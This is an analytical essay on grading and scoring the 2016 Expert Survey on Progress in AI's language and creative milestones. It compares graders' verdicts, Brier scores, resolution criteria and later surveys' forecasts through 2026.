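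Levermore's and Alexander's 2023 tables differ on only one of the 32 milestones, the history essay, but this is weak evidence that the descriptions are clear, because the two compared notes online before Alexander published. Until then, Alexander had planned to grade transcription, translation, StarCraft, the essay and explaining a game-playing machine's moves differently from Levermore. He had misremembered the transcription milestone, which requires the accuracy of a typical human, not of the best transcribers. Levermore changed his own verdicts on StarCraft and on explaining moves.

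### Where the wording leaves room

The table gives one milestone for each main source of doubt.

| Source of doubt | Milestone | Reason to count it as met | Reason to count it as unmet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A comparator nobody has tested | Translation (an untrained bilingual) | Models have matched professionals, who should be better | Nobody has compared models with untrained bilinguals |
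| "Any" or "most" with no pass mark | Factoid questions ("any") | Systems with search get nearly all easy questions right | They still invent some answers |
| Commercial success standing in for quality | Top 40 song | "Rubberz" reached No. 58, and a leading lab could probably do better | No song known to be machine-made has reached the Top 40 |
| A tool that later changed | History essay ("plagiarism detectors") | Models' essays pass programs that look for copied text | The same companies now also sell detectors of AI text |
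| Feasibility without a demonstration | Speech from subtitled films | Researchers have shown that the main steps work | Nobody has built a system that learns a language from films |

More evidence, such as a test of models against untrained bilinguals, would settle some of these disputes. But no experiment can show whether "any" question means every question or a typical one, or whether a detector of AI text counts as a plagiarism detector. AI Impacts could explain what it meant, but that wouldn't reveal what the 42 people who forecast the essay milestone had in mind.

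Graders also change the comparison group when they paraphrase a milestone. Alexander's table compares machines with "the best humans" at folding laundry, where the survey specified the median clothing store employee, and with the best human players at Atari, where the survey specified professional game testers. In *Atari early* (2020), written after DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the usual benchmark, Grace thought it more likely than not that the Atari task was feasible. Three years later, Alexander and Levermore both marked it unmet.

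Her post also shows a good way to handle words like "all" and "any". The milestone covers all Atari games, and Wikipedia listed 381 for the Atari 2600 console in 2012. The benchmark's designers narrowed the list to 123 suitable games and picked 50 of them at random. If Agent57 would have failed on 12 of the 123, a random draw of 50 would include none of those 12 only about once in 800 tries, so success on the sample is good evidence about the rest. Developers had eight years to tune their methods to these 50 games, but Grace doubted that this mattered much. A factoid test could likewise draw its questions at random from what people type into search engines, though the grader would still have to choose a pass mark.

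It is unclear whether the chart itself matters for the two song milestones. AI Impacts' *Automation of music production* summarises them as "top quality music". By that standard, a brilliant song that missed the chart because nobody promoted it should count, and a weak song that charted through clever marketing shouldn't. A grader who goes by the chart would decide both cases the other way.

### Feasible but unseen

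Levermore's point that a feasible task may not have happened yet has larger consequences than it seems.

The survey counts a task as feasible once a lab could have a working system within a year, so a sound public demonstration shows that the task was feasible at least a year earlier. Kim and colleagues published their comparison of Whisper with human listeners in February 2024, but OpenAI had released Whisper in late 2022. Transcription was therefore feasible by about the end of 2021, more than two years before the survey's aggregate forecast date. Graders who date a milestone by its first convincing evidence will tend to make forecasts look earlier, relative to events, than they were.

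Levermore allowed for this by comparing what labs had publicly achieved by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, with respondents' forecasts for five and a half years. The ten-year forecasts need the same one-year allowance. Respondents answered in May and June 2016, so a task that was feasible at their ten-year mark might not be done until May or June 2027. A machine-made song that enters the Top 40 in spring 2027 would show that the milestone had been feasible at the ten-year mark, but one that enters in 2028 would not be evidence either way.

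The lack of a demonstration is much harder to interpret, because it depends on whether anyone wanted to give one. Let $p$ be the probability that a task is feasible, before a grader looks for demonstrations, and $q$ the chance that someone would have demonstrated it publicly if it were. Then

$$P(\text{feasible} \mid \text{no demonstration}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)}$$

If a grader starts with a 50% probability ($p$) that models can do a task, and a 90% probability ($q$) that someone would have demonstrated it if they could, finding no demonstration cuts the first probability to 9%. If $q$ is 10%, it only falls to 47%. Speech recognition is close to the first case, since many companies sell it and publish their results. Learning a language from films is close to the second, since developers have no commercial reason to try it.

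Levermore based his verdict on the essay on the lack of a publicised success, which assumes a high $q$. But the people most likely to have such an essay in early 2023 were students who had handed it in as their own work, and they had good reason to keep quiet.

Labs can also have a capability before they show it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that GPT-4 seemed fully developed by the paper's February cutoff but leaves it out, partly because counting it went against the paper's criteria.

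Even a grader with full access to a lab would have to decide what "could implement it" means. Grace asked whether success within a year was more likely than not, and a grader who required near-certainty would often reach a different verdict. The definition limits the lab's time but not its money. If a lab generated a million songs and paid thousands of listeners to find the best one, it wouldn't be obvious whether the system had composed a hit or the listeners had discovered one.

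### Resolution criteria on forecasting platforms

Levermore suggests that questions about what has happened would be easier to score than questions about what is feasible. Forecasting platforms mostly ask the first kind. On Metaculus, for example, each question has resolution criteria, which are written conditions that determine the answer.

In a 2022 Metaculus question similar to the bestseller milestone, 99 forecasters estimated when an AI-generated book would first make the New York Times list. Their combined estimate was October 2029. The 2016 survey's aggregate date was 2049, although its question was easier in one respect, because a book only had to be good enough for the list. Anyone who expects a machine's novel on the list in 2029 should expect AI to be able to write one by 2028. The two groups may have had different views of AI, but they may also have had different books in mind,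 since "AI-generated" could cover a book that a person planned and edited.

A comment on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, shows how much such a definition matters. It concerned a Metaculus question on whether an AI song would make a top 20 before 2027. The commenter asked whether an "ai created song" included one that people wrote and an AI sang, or one with a few machine-made loops in the background. His estimate ranged from about 80% to 5% depending on the answer. A Stanford class handout (2025) gave students the claim that an AI-written novel would reach the Times list by 2028 and let each group revise the claim before evaluating it.

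Written criteria help most with problems like this one, where defining authorship removes most of the doubt. They work less well when they require that something has been done, rather than that AI could do it. Metaculus has a question on general AI that requires one system to answer expert questions, pass programming interviews, assemble a LEGO set and pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human. Alexander quotes a leading forecaster on the site who was less worried about whether an AI could do all this than about whether anyone would put one through all the tests, so the forecast was partly about what test organisers would do.

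### Judges, and forecasts of what judges will say

If criteria can't cover everything, a panel can decide. Alexander used three judges for his 2023 grades. Many of the possible forecasting questions in *Long list of AI questions* rely on a "resolution council", a group that would make the subjective decisions.

A panel averages out individual mistakes. If each of three judges is right 70% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. But voting doesn't correct a misreading of the wording that the judges share. The panel also decides after the forecasters have answered. If a council ruled in 2027 that AI vocals alone were enough, that ruling would make the Astral Codex Ten commenter's 80% forecast look good and his 5% forecast look bad. Publishing a few sample rulings in advance would help.

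The Forecasting Research Institute has people predict a panel's future verdict. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, the general public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their forecasts of whether more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The question defines this as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance. The panelists will vote on the outcome, so nobody has to settle what general intelligence is. But a footnote in the same post uses a different standard, describing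 a system that outperforms "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of tasks.

An earlier LEAP question caused a dispute over how to report the answers. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then predicted what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030. The Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but respondents had predicted a share of votes, not the probability of rapid progress.

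The difference can be large, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed with worked examples. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the share is

$$0.23 \times 85 + 0.77 \times 20 \approx 35$$

if the scoring rule penalises the square of the error, as LEAP's does. If the rule penalised the plain size of the error, her best answer would be 20, the likelier of the two results. She believes 23% throughout. Few people do this calculation in the middle of a survey, and one respondent, a superforecaster, said he had misread the question.

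The Institute corrected its report, which now gives the 23% as a predicted share of panelists. It still defended asking the question this way, because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct answer could never be scored. Ezra Karger of the Institute added that an expert who would call any outcome rapid progress can still make a useful prediction about his colleagues. titotal agreed that scoring matters, but replied that someone who predicts a 50% vote might think rapid progress has a 50% chance, or might think the panelists answer at random. He suggests also asking for the probability directly.

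A related method, reciprocal scoring, has forecasters predict one another's present judgments. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes it for risks where nobody can wait to see the outcome. Both methods reward people for anticipating a consensus, so they are limited by what the group knows. In 2022 researchers gave future dates for several tasks that Alexander's judges considered already done, so a panel might recognise an achievement years late.

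### Benchmark thresholds

Forecasts of scores on a named benchmark can be checked without a panel of graders. In an AI Digest survey, 421 people predicted the best scores AI systems would reach on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and that the actual best score was 40.7%.

Even these questions did not all have clear answers. Epoch AI's analysis first gave the result for OSWorld, which tests computer use, as 66.3%, and a later correction raised it to 72.6%. The result for RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, came from five of its seven tasks. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category, so the question had no answer. An outside reference can disappear after a forecast is made, much as the meaning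 of "plagiarism detector" changed after the essay milestone was written.

Benchmarks can also contain errors, so a question can resolve clearly on a faulty score. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath that fixed errors in 42% of its problems. In a February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems that was also in the AI Digest survey, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

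The more serious worry is whether the number measures what people wanted to know. The same forecasters who were almost exactly right about FrontierMath expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. Similarly, in translation, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in WMT's automatic ranking, but human raters did not confirm that result.

### The essay milestone rewritten

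Since Levermore and Alexander's tables differ only on the essay, it is a good one to rewrite so that two strangers would grade it alike. A precise version might read:

Will anyone publish, by 28 June 2027, the results of a test in which one AI system answers 20 questions, drawn at random from past long-essay questions in the AP US History exam, and at least 16 of the answers get a median mark of 5 or 6 out of 6? The organiser must enter each question once, with the exam's marking scheme, and must not edit the answer. Three teachers, each with at least three years' experience of teaching AP US History, must separately mark every answer using that scheme. The answers must be mixed with an equal number of students' essays, and the teachers must not know which is which. Turnitin's similarity report, at its default settings, must match less than 15% of the words in each answer, and its AI-writing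 score doesn't count. If Turnitin has closed or dropped the report, the organiser may use any program that compares texts with published web pages.

A leading 2026 model would probably pass, but the question could easily resolve as no because nobody had run the test. Marking would take only 20 hours at ten minutes an essay, but comparing translation models with untrained bilinguals would also have been little work, and nobody did it. The survey's organisers could promise to run the test themselves, but they would be testing the best model they could get, and the original question was about what a lab could build in a year.

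The rewriting also changes the task. An AP long essay is a short exam answer written from memory, while an essay for a history class may take two weeks and need sources and footnotes. Invented references, one of the main faults of early ChatGPT essays, would hardly matter in the new version. Past questions and sample answers are online, so both may be in a model's training data. A system with 15 good answers fails and one with 16 passes, though the difference is trivial.

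The new description is about 170 words long, while the original has 17 words and an example. The whole 2016 survey took about twelve minutes, which left little room for descriptions as long as the new one. Long questions can also be misread. LEAP's question on rapid progress, with its scenarios, ran to three and a half pages, and titotal suspects that its length is partly why people misread it. No one could have written condition 4 in 2016, because there was no AI-writing score to exclude.

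### The case for loose wording

The original wording is about whether a machine can do a student's history homework, which is something people care about. Researchers from any specialty could understand it in a few seconds, and it still makes sense ten years later.

If the survey had defined its milestones by the benchmarks of 2016, the questions would have been more precise, but some milestones would have counted as met too early. Had the organisers defined transcription as matching professional transcribers on Switchboard, the best-known test of the time, Microsoft's result would have met the definition in October 2016 without any test of noise or accents. For factoids they might have picked SQuAD, a Stanford test published in June 2016, in which a system reads a Wikipedia paragraph and marks the words that answer a question. Systems from Alibaba and Microsoft narrowly exceeded the human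 score in January 2018. The milestone would then have counted as met five years before the aggregate date, even though the systems had to be given the right paragraph.

Loose wording also let graders use evidence nobody could have planned for, such as OpenScholar's comparison with experts. But it makes a verdict depend on the grader, which is tolerable if graders give their reasons and say which reading of the milestone they used.

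The organisers could have used both kinds of wording. titotal advised LEAP to ask directly what people believe and add a question that someone can score, which would have suited the 2016 survey too. Each respondent could have forecast two milestones, each in a loose and a precise version, instead of four in a loose version only. That would have halved the number of people per milestone, to between 12 and 26.

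## How accurate the forecasts were

In the first half of 2023, two graders checked the 2016 forecasts, and both thought the researchers had done well. Levermore judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones by February. He estimated that respondents had expected about 9 by then. Alexander, whose essay came out in June, counted 11 and found the forecasts too early as often as too late. The extra milestone was the history essay.

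Both used only the answers to the fixed-probabilities form, since nobody could properly score the fixed-years answers before mid-2026.

### Levermore's score

Levermore used the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts stated as probabilities. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to milestone $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if AI reached it and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives every milestone a 50% probability always scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.33. The respondents scored 0.21.

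For this calculation, he needed each milestone's probability at his cutoff, 5.5 years after the survey, but the medians only give the years for 10%, 50% and 90%. He used the highest of these probabilities whose year had passed, or 10% if none had. The essay milestone had a 10% chance at 2 years and a 50% chance at 7, so he counted it as 10% at 5.5 years. A straight line between the two points gives 38%.

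He describes this rounding as unfair to the respondents, but that is true only for milestones that AI reached. If the essay milestone counts as met, their penalty under the rule is $0.9^2 = 0.81$, compared with 0.38 using the straight-line figure. If it counts as unmet, their penalty is 0.01 instead of 0.14. The rule therefore makes the score depend much more on whether each milestone counts as met than the respondents' answers justify.

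The rule also gives a 50% forecast a score of 0.25 whether or not the task was met, so Levermore's overall score didn't change when he reversed his verdict on StarCraft, for which he used a forecast of 50%. The rise from his original 0.19 to 0.21 came entirely from the other verdict he changed, on explaining a machine's moves, for which he used 10%. In a comment on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, he gave 0.21 as the score if the essay also counted as met, but he calculated that before changing his verdicts. With the changes, it is 0.24.

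He also tested whether different dates would have improved the respondents' score. It would have been 0.27 if every date had been 1.5 times later, and 0.29 if 1.5 times sooner. When he shuffled the forecasts randomly among the milestones, the score was 0.31, though he did this only once.

The margins are probably smaller than this. Applying his stated rule to the published medians reproduces the respondents' 0.21, but gives only 0.24 for the later dates and 0.25 for the sooner ones. Counting forecasts below 10% as zero raises the figure for the later dates to 0.27, so he may have done that. The respondents still do better than both alternatives, but by about half as much.

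### Alexander's tally

Alexander compared the year by which respondents gave each milestone a 50% chance of happening with the year it happened. He counted six milestones that came earlier than forecast and six that came later, and concluded that the forecasts were not consistently too early or too late.

The count understates how many milestones came late. The six it lists as late appear to be the ones that were still unmet when their dates arrived, including translation and phone banking. Three more, including factoid questions, were met six months to a year after their dates, and he seems to have treated those as on time. The count was also bound to miss some late milestones because it was taken in 2023, when a milestone dated 2026 could already be early but couldn't yet be late. All six early milestones were dated 2026.

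His "exactly right" for the essay also depends on using the fixed-probabilities date of 2023. The paper's pooled date was 2026, three years after language models did the task.

Levermore also noted that, of the milestones respondents had been 90% sure of, only beating humans at the game Angry Birds was not achieved. He attributed this mostly to a lack of interest, since no lab had seriously tried.

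### The thirteen language and creative milestones in 2023

Levermore's rule puts twelve of the thirteen at 10% and factoid questions at 50%. He judged that AI had reached four of them: transcription and the three kinds of question. Three of those were at 10% and cost 0.81 each, factoid questions cost 0.25, and the nine unmet ones cost 0.01 each:

$$\frac{3 \times 0.81 + 0.25 + 9 \times 0.01}{13} = \frac{2.77}{13} \approx 0.21$$

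This is the same as his score for all 32. If only the verdict on the essay changes to met, the essay adds 0.81 to the total instead of 0.01, and the score rises to 3.57/13, or about 0.27. So whether respondents did better or worse than someone who always says 50% depends on one disputed verdict. With the essay counted as met, forecasts with dates 1.5 times sooner would also have scored 0.27, so the respondents' advantage over a more optimistic group disappears.

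Most of that swing comes from the rounding. With linear interpolation between the medians, the score is 0.22 using Levermore's verdicts and 0.24 if the essay milestone is counted as met. By the same interpolation, respondents expected AI to reach about 2.9 of the thirteen milestones by then, and it had reached four or five. They expected it to reach 6.3 of the other 19, and Levermore counted six. This fits his impression that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and slower in games and robotics, though the numbers are too small to prove it.

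A reader commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* suggested a way to score the fixed-years answers early. It assumes that a milestone has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, so that a 50% chance within ten years becomes

$$1 - (1 - 0.5)^{5.5/10} \approx 32\%$$

within 5.5 years. The reader expected these answers to score worse, because the fixed-years form tends to produce later dates, and doubted that a constant chance was realistic. For the thirteen milestones they actually score better, at 0.18 with Levermore's verdicts and 0.23 with the essay met.

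### The score at the ten-year mark

The fixed-years answers need no such assumption by mid-2026, because the question asked for the chance within ten years. The table compares the medians that AI Impacts published with the verdicts on both readings. The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the verdict.

| Milestone | Chance by 2026 | Aggregate date | Lenient reading | Strict reading | Lenient penalty | Strict penalty |
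| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newly discovered language | 20% | 2033 | Unmet | Unmet | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Speech from subtitles | 30% | 2026 | Met, 2023 | Unmet | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Translation | 50% | 2024 | Met, November 2024 | Unmet | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Phone banking | 40% | 2024 | Unmet | Unmet | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Transcription | 65% | 2024 | Met, end of 2022 | Met, February 2024 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
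| Reading aloud | 50% | 2025 | Met, 2025 | Unmet | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Factoid questions | 50% | 2023 | Met, early 2025 | Unmet | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Open-ended factual questions | 50% | 2026 | Met, November 2024 | Unmet | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Questions without a definite answer | 40% | 2026 | Met, April 2023 | Met, November 2024 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| History essay | 25% | 2026 | Met, March 2023 | Unmet | 0.56 | 0.06 |
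| Top-40 song | 27.5% | 2027 | Met, mid-2026 | Unmet | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Song by a known artist | 60% | 2027 | Met, November 2025 | Unmet | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Bestselling novel | 1% | 2049 | Unmet | Unmet | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Total met, and average penalty** | 5.1 expected | | 10 | 2 | **0.26** | **0.17** |

The respondents did fairly well on the strict reading and slightly worse than always saying 50% on the lenient one. For scale, they would have scored 0.40 if AI had reached all thirteen milestones and 0.18 if it had reached none.

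A better benchmark is the score these forecasts would get if they were perfectly calibrated, meaning that AI reached 20% of the milestones given a 20% chance, 50% of those given a 50% chance, and so on. The expected penalty for a forecast $p$ is then $p(1-p)$, which averages 0.21 over the thirteen forecasts. The strict score is a little better than that and the lenient score a little worse.

The two readings disagree about whether eight milestones were met. Four of these had 50% forecasts, which get the same score whatever the outcome, so the difference between the scores of 0.17 and 0.26 comes entirely from the other four. Under the lenient reading, the forecasts score worse on subtitled films, the essay and the Top 40 song, and better on the song by a known artist.

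The fixed-probabilities answers can also be scored at ten years with almost no rounding, because most of those medians fall exactly at ten years. In these answers, nine of the thirteen milestones have a 50% chance of being reached within ten years, phone banking and factoid questions have a 90% chance, and the newly discovered language and the novel have a 10% chance.

| Forecasts | Expected to be met | Score, lenient reading | Score, strict reading |
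| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-years form | 5.1 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Fixed-probabilities form | 6.5 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Always 50% | 6.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Which form was more accurate therefore depends on whether the reading is strict or lenient. The fixed-years respondents did better on the strict reading because they were more cautious. On the lenient reading, the difference is too small to be meaningful.

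The two 90% forecasts account for most of the error on the strict reading, at 0.81 each. The phone banking forecast was wrong on both readings. That miss is more informative than the one on Angry Birds, because companies had a strong commercial reason to automate their telephone service and several tried.

### Were the probabilities about right?

Grouping the fixed-years forecasts by size shows where respondents were too cautious or too bold.

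| Chance given by 2026 | Milestones | Expected to be met | Met, lenient reading | Met, strict reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% to 30% | 5 | 1.0 | 3 | 0 |
| 40% to 50% | 6 | 2.8 | 5 | 1 |
| 60% to 65% | 2 | 1.3 | 2 | 1 |

On both readings, milestones with higher forecasts were more likely to be met. On the lenient reading, respondents underestimated progress in every group, most of all among the tasks they thought unlikely, while on the strict reading they overestimated it in every group. The lenient reading is closer to the survey's question, and it suggests that respondents were too cautious about language and creative work. However, several of the lenient verdicts were close, so the true number of feasible tasks could easily be a few lower than ten.

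### Which came early and in what order

On the lenient reading, seven milestones came roughly one to three years before their aggregate forecast dates. The essay, subtitled films and questions without a definite answer were furthest ahead of forecast. Translation and reading aloud arrived in the forecast year, and factoid questions and phone banking were late. The forecast dates for the newly discovered language and the novel haven't arrived yet.

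The strict reading gives nearly the opposite result. Models met the milestone for answering questions without a definite answer ahead of forecast and the one for transcription on time, but seven others were still unmet in mid-2026, after their forecast dates. Three of those seven were forecast for 2026, so they were at most months late.

Respondents were right about which tasks were far off. They put the two songs, the newly discovered language and the novel last. On the lenient reading, the two songs were the last of the ten milestones to be met, and the other two remain unmet. The rank correlation between the aggregate dates and the lenient dates, with the three unmet milestones tied for last, is about 0.5, on a scale from 1 (identical order) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed).

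Almost all of that correlation comes from the last four milestones. Among the nine forecast for 2023 to 2026, the correlation is about −0.2, so respondents ordered them no better than chance. For example, they expected phone banking before the essay, but the essay came first. The aggregate forecasts for these nine span less than three years, and groups of a few dozen people could hardly have ordered them reliably.

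The forecasts were still more accurate than if respondents had given all thirteen milestones their average forecast of 39%. That would have scored 0.32 instead of 0.26 on the lenient reading, and 0.19 instead of 0.17 on the strict reading. The second improvement is small because only two milestones were met on the strict reading.

### How much weight the scores can bear

If the thirteen outcomes were independent, the number of milestones met would rarely differ from the expected 5.1 by more than three, and ten would be a serious failure of calibration. But language models alone account for five of the ten, namely translation, the three kinds of question and the essay. If engineers had developed language models five years later and everything else had happened when it did, AI would have met five milestones by mid-2026 on the lenient reading, almost exactly the expected number, and the score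 would have been 0.21. So the lenient result may mostly show that respondents failed to foresee one technology.

The forecasts also come from small groups. Each median in the fixed-years column comes from perhaps 13 to 24 people, so a few different respondents could have changed it noticeably. The 27.5% for the Top 40 song is presumably the midpoint between two people's answers. Respondents gave the song by a known artist more than twice that probability, though the two tasks are similar, and some of the gap may be random. If the essay's median had been 50% instead of 25%, the lenient score would have been 0.24.

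Each respondent saw only four milestones, so the scores for these thirteen forecasts measure the combined answers of many people. Individual researchers probably did worse, because combining forecasts cancels some individual errors. Grace and colleagues cite evidence that this can improve greatly on a random individual's prediction.

The lenient score depends most on how the novel milestone is graded. Respondents gave it a 1% chance, so a grader who counts it as met, perhaps because of *Daggermouth*, would add a penalty of 0.98 and raise the score from 0.26 to 0.34. A grader who rejects the weak evidence on subtitled films and the Top 40 song would lower the score to 0.20. Reasonable lenient graders could therefore score these forecasts above or below 0.25.

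Hindsight also affects the verdicts. The case for the Top 40 song depends on the chart position "Rubberz" reached in August 2026. A grader working on 30 June would probably have marked the song unmet, giving a lenient score of 0.23. A grader who already knows the forecast dates may accept evidence more readily if it comes from a year that fits them. Judges who had never seen the forecasts could date the milestones without that influence, but neither Levermore nor Alexander graded that way.

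## What researchers answered when asked again from 2019 to 2024

Researchers answered versions of the 2016 questions in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 respondents did worse than the 2016 group, at least on the lenient reading, even though they knew more and were forecasting over a shorter period. If the 2016 group had real insight into when machines would manage these tasks, later groups should have done at least as well.

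### The later surveys

Zhang and colleagues contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, mostly in September and October 2019, and got usable forecasts from 296. They repeated 18 of the 32 milestones, including seven of the thirteen language and creative ones, but changed the wording. Respondents now estimated when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", a stricter condition than being feasible. The history essay became a 10-page college essay, and the song and the novel had to actually reach the charts.

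The surveys of 2022 (738 respondents) and 2023 (2,778) went back to the 2016 wording. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the later survey surveyed authors from six publication venues instead of two, offered a $50 reward and collected around 250 estimates per task.

Another 1,580 researchers answered the 2024 survey. Katja Grace, who leads the project, wrote in July 2025 that its results should be out soon (in reply to AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*), but no milestone dates from it appear to be public yet.

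The table gives the years when each survey's forecasts reached a 50% chance. The aggregate dates combine answers to both forms of the question. The medians, as listed by Alexander, come only from the fixed-probabilities form, so they are comparable only with each other.

| Milestone | 2016 survey, aggregate | 2019 survey, aggregate | 2016 survey, median | 2022 survey, median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
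| Newly discovered language | 2033 | not asked | 2036 | 2032 |
| Speech from subtitles | 2026 | not asked | 2026 | 2028 |
| Translation | 2024 | 2025 | 2023 | 2027 |
| Phone banking | 2024 | 2026 | 2022 | 2027 |
| Transcription | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Reading aloud | 2025 | 2023 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Factoid questions | 2023 | not asked | 2021 | 2026.5 |
| Open-ended factual questions | 2026 | not asked | 2026 | 2027 |
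| Questions without a definite answer | 2026 | not asked | 2026 | 2032 |
| History essay | 2026 | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Top-40 song | 2027 | 2028 | 2026 | 2029 |
| Song by a known artist | 2027 | not asked | 2026 | 2027 |
| Bestselling novel | 2049 | 2034 | 2046 | 2032 |

Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 forecast for the song by a known artist was at least a 50% chance by 2028. Across the 32 repeated tasks, the aggregate dates were on average one year earlier than in 2022, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Their chart sorts the tasks by the size of the move, and the newly discovered language and the novel are at the end with the tasks that moved earlier by the most. If the 11 tasks at the other end are the ones that moved later, the history essay is the only one of the thirteen that did, in a survey taken eleven months after ChatGPT came out.

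### Why the novel has two dates for 2016

Zhang and colleagues report that the forecast date for AI writing a bestselling novel fell from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in theirs. The original paper on the 2016 survey gives 2049 instead of 2059, though both figures come from the same 27 people.

The original paper averaged the respondents' curves. Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of the curves' shape parameters and the median of their scale parameters, and drew one curve from those two numbers. It reaches 50% at 2058.8. When they averaged the curves as a check, they got 2049.5. The results differ so much because respondents disagreed so much. Of the 12 who got the fixed-years form, half gave the novel a chance of 1% or less within ten years, and a quarter gave it at least 41%. The high forecasts move the averaged curve's date earlier but have little effect on the medians.

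The choice of method also affects the 2019 survey's results. By medians, 13 of the 18 repeated milestones moved earlier, and the forecast for the Top 40 song moved from 2038.9 to 2031.2. By averages, only seven moved earlier, and the forecast for the song barely changed (2027.9 and 2028.0). The forecast for the novel moved earlier by 24.7 or 14.7 years, depending on the method. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress in language models may be the reason.

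### Tasks that were months away

The 2022 survey closed on 3 August, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months later. Alexander's three judges decided that ChatGPT met five more milestones. According to his table, respondents had put sorting long lists 5 years away, factoid questions 4.5, open-ended questions 5, questions without a definite answer 10 and explaining moves in a game 9. His text gives four years for factoid questions instead of 4.5.

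Two other language tasks could be added to that list. Respondents expected AI to manage the essay in three years, and Alexander dates it to 2023. They expected transcription in five years, and OpenAI released Whisper the month after the survey closed. Alexander marks transcription as achieved in 2022 in his table for the 2016 survey, but as unmet in his table for the 2022 survey.

His dates for the question-answering tasks are early, but the finding holds with the later dates from the lenient reading. All ten language and creative milestones met on that reading arrived 1.5 to 9 years before their 2022 medians, with an average miss of 3.5 years. The 2016 medians missed the same ten by 1.8 years on average, some too early and some too late. Adding phone banking, which the 2016 respondents put at least four years too early, raises the 2016 average miss only to about 2.0 years.

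The strict reading, which requires public proof, supports the opposite conclusion, that the 2022 respondents were right to push the dates back. By mid-2026, nine of the thirteen milestones had passed their 2016 median date without anyone publicly satisfying the full description, but only one, the essay, had passed its 2022 date that way.

The 2022 respondents also gave future dates for things that machines had already done. The poker program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected that a machine could win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Alexander's judges decided that machines could group unfamiliar images and write simple Python code in 2021, while respondents gave 2025 for both. Grace and colleagues kept every 2016 task in the later surveys, whether or not they thought a machine could already do it. Of the 18 tasks they compared with the 2016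 answers, 15 had later dates in the new surveys and three had earlier ones.

### Do people just give the same distance every time?

Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, and would choose the same number in any year. A person who always answers "six years" would seem accurate if asked six years before the event, but far off if asked a month before it.

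If researchers had kept giving the same number of years, the forecast dates would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. The median move was three years over all 32 tasks and two years over the thirteen language and creative ones. In 2016, seven of those thirteen were forecast to be exactly ten years away. In 2022 they would still have been ten years away if researchers had repeated their answers, and four years away if the dates had not changed. The average was 6.1 years, so the habit of repeating an answer explains perhaps a third of the result. The 2019 answers fit that habit even less well. The aggregate dates for the six nearer language and creative tasks were only 0.3 years later on average, although more than three years had passed and the question had become harder.

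A later date can also be perfectly consistent. A forecaster who learns that a task is still unmet after six years should rule out those six years and spread the probability over the rest. If $F(t)$ is her original chance that the task is feasible within $t$ years, her new 50% point is the $T$ at which

$$F(T) = \frac{1 + F(6)}{2}$$

For translation, the 2016 medians were a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 7 and 90% within 15. Straight lines between those points give a 40% chance by 2022. Assuming AI could not yet do the task in 2022, the updated median is the point where the original forecast reaches 70%, halfway between 40% and 100%. That is 11 years after 2016, in 2027, which was also the median answer in 2022. The same calculation for all thirteen tasks gives a typical remaining wait of 5.2 years, and the typical answer in 2022 was 5.

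So most of the 2022 dates are about what the 2016 respondents would have given if they had known only that AI could not yet do the tasks. This reflects worse on the forecasts than habit would, because there had been a lot of progress by then, including GPT-3 and WebGPT. The two clear exceptions are writing a novel and translating a newly discovered language, which respondents put ten years away when the calculation gives about 25 and 16 years, respectively.

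### Did respondents think it was a trick question?

Respondents to a survey about the future probably assume that no machine can yet do the tasks it lists. If they know of a system that seems to do one, they may decide that the question is about something harder. This would explain the poker answer, though Alexander notes that a few respondents answered zero for tasks already achieved.

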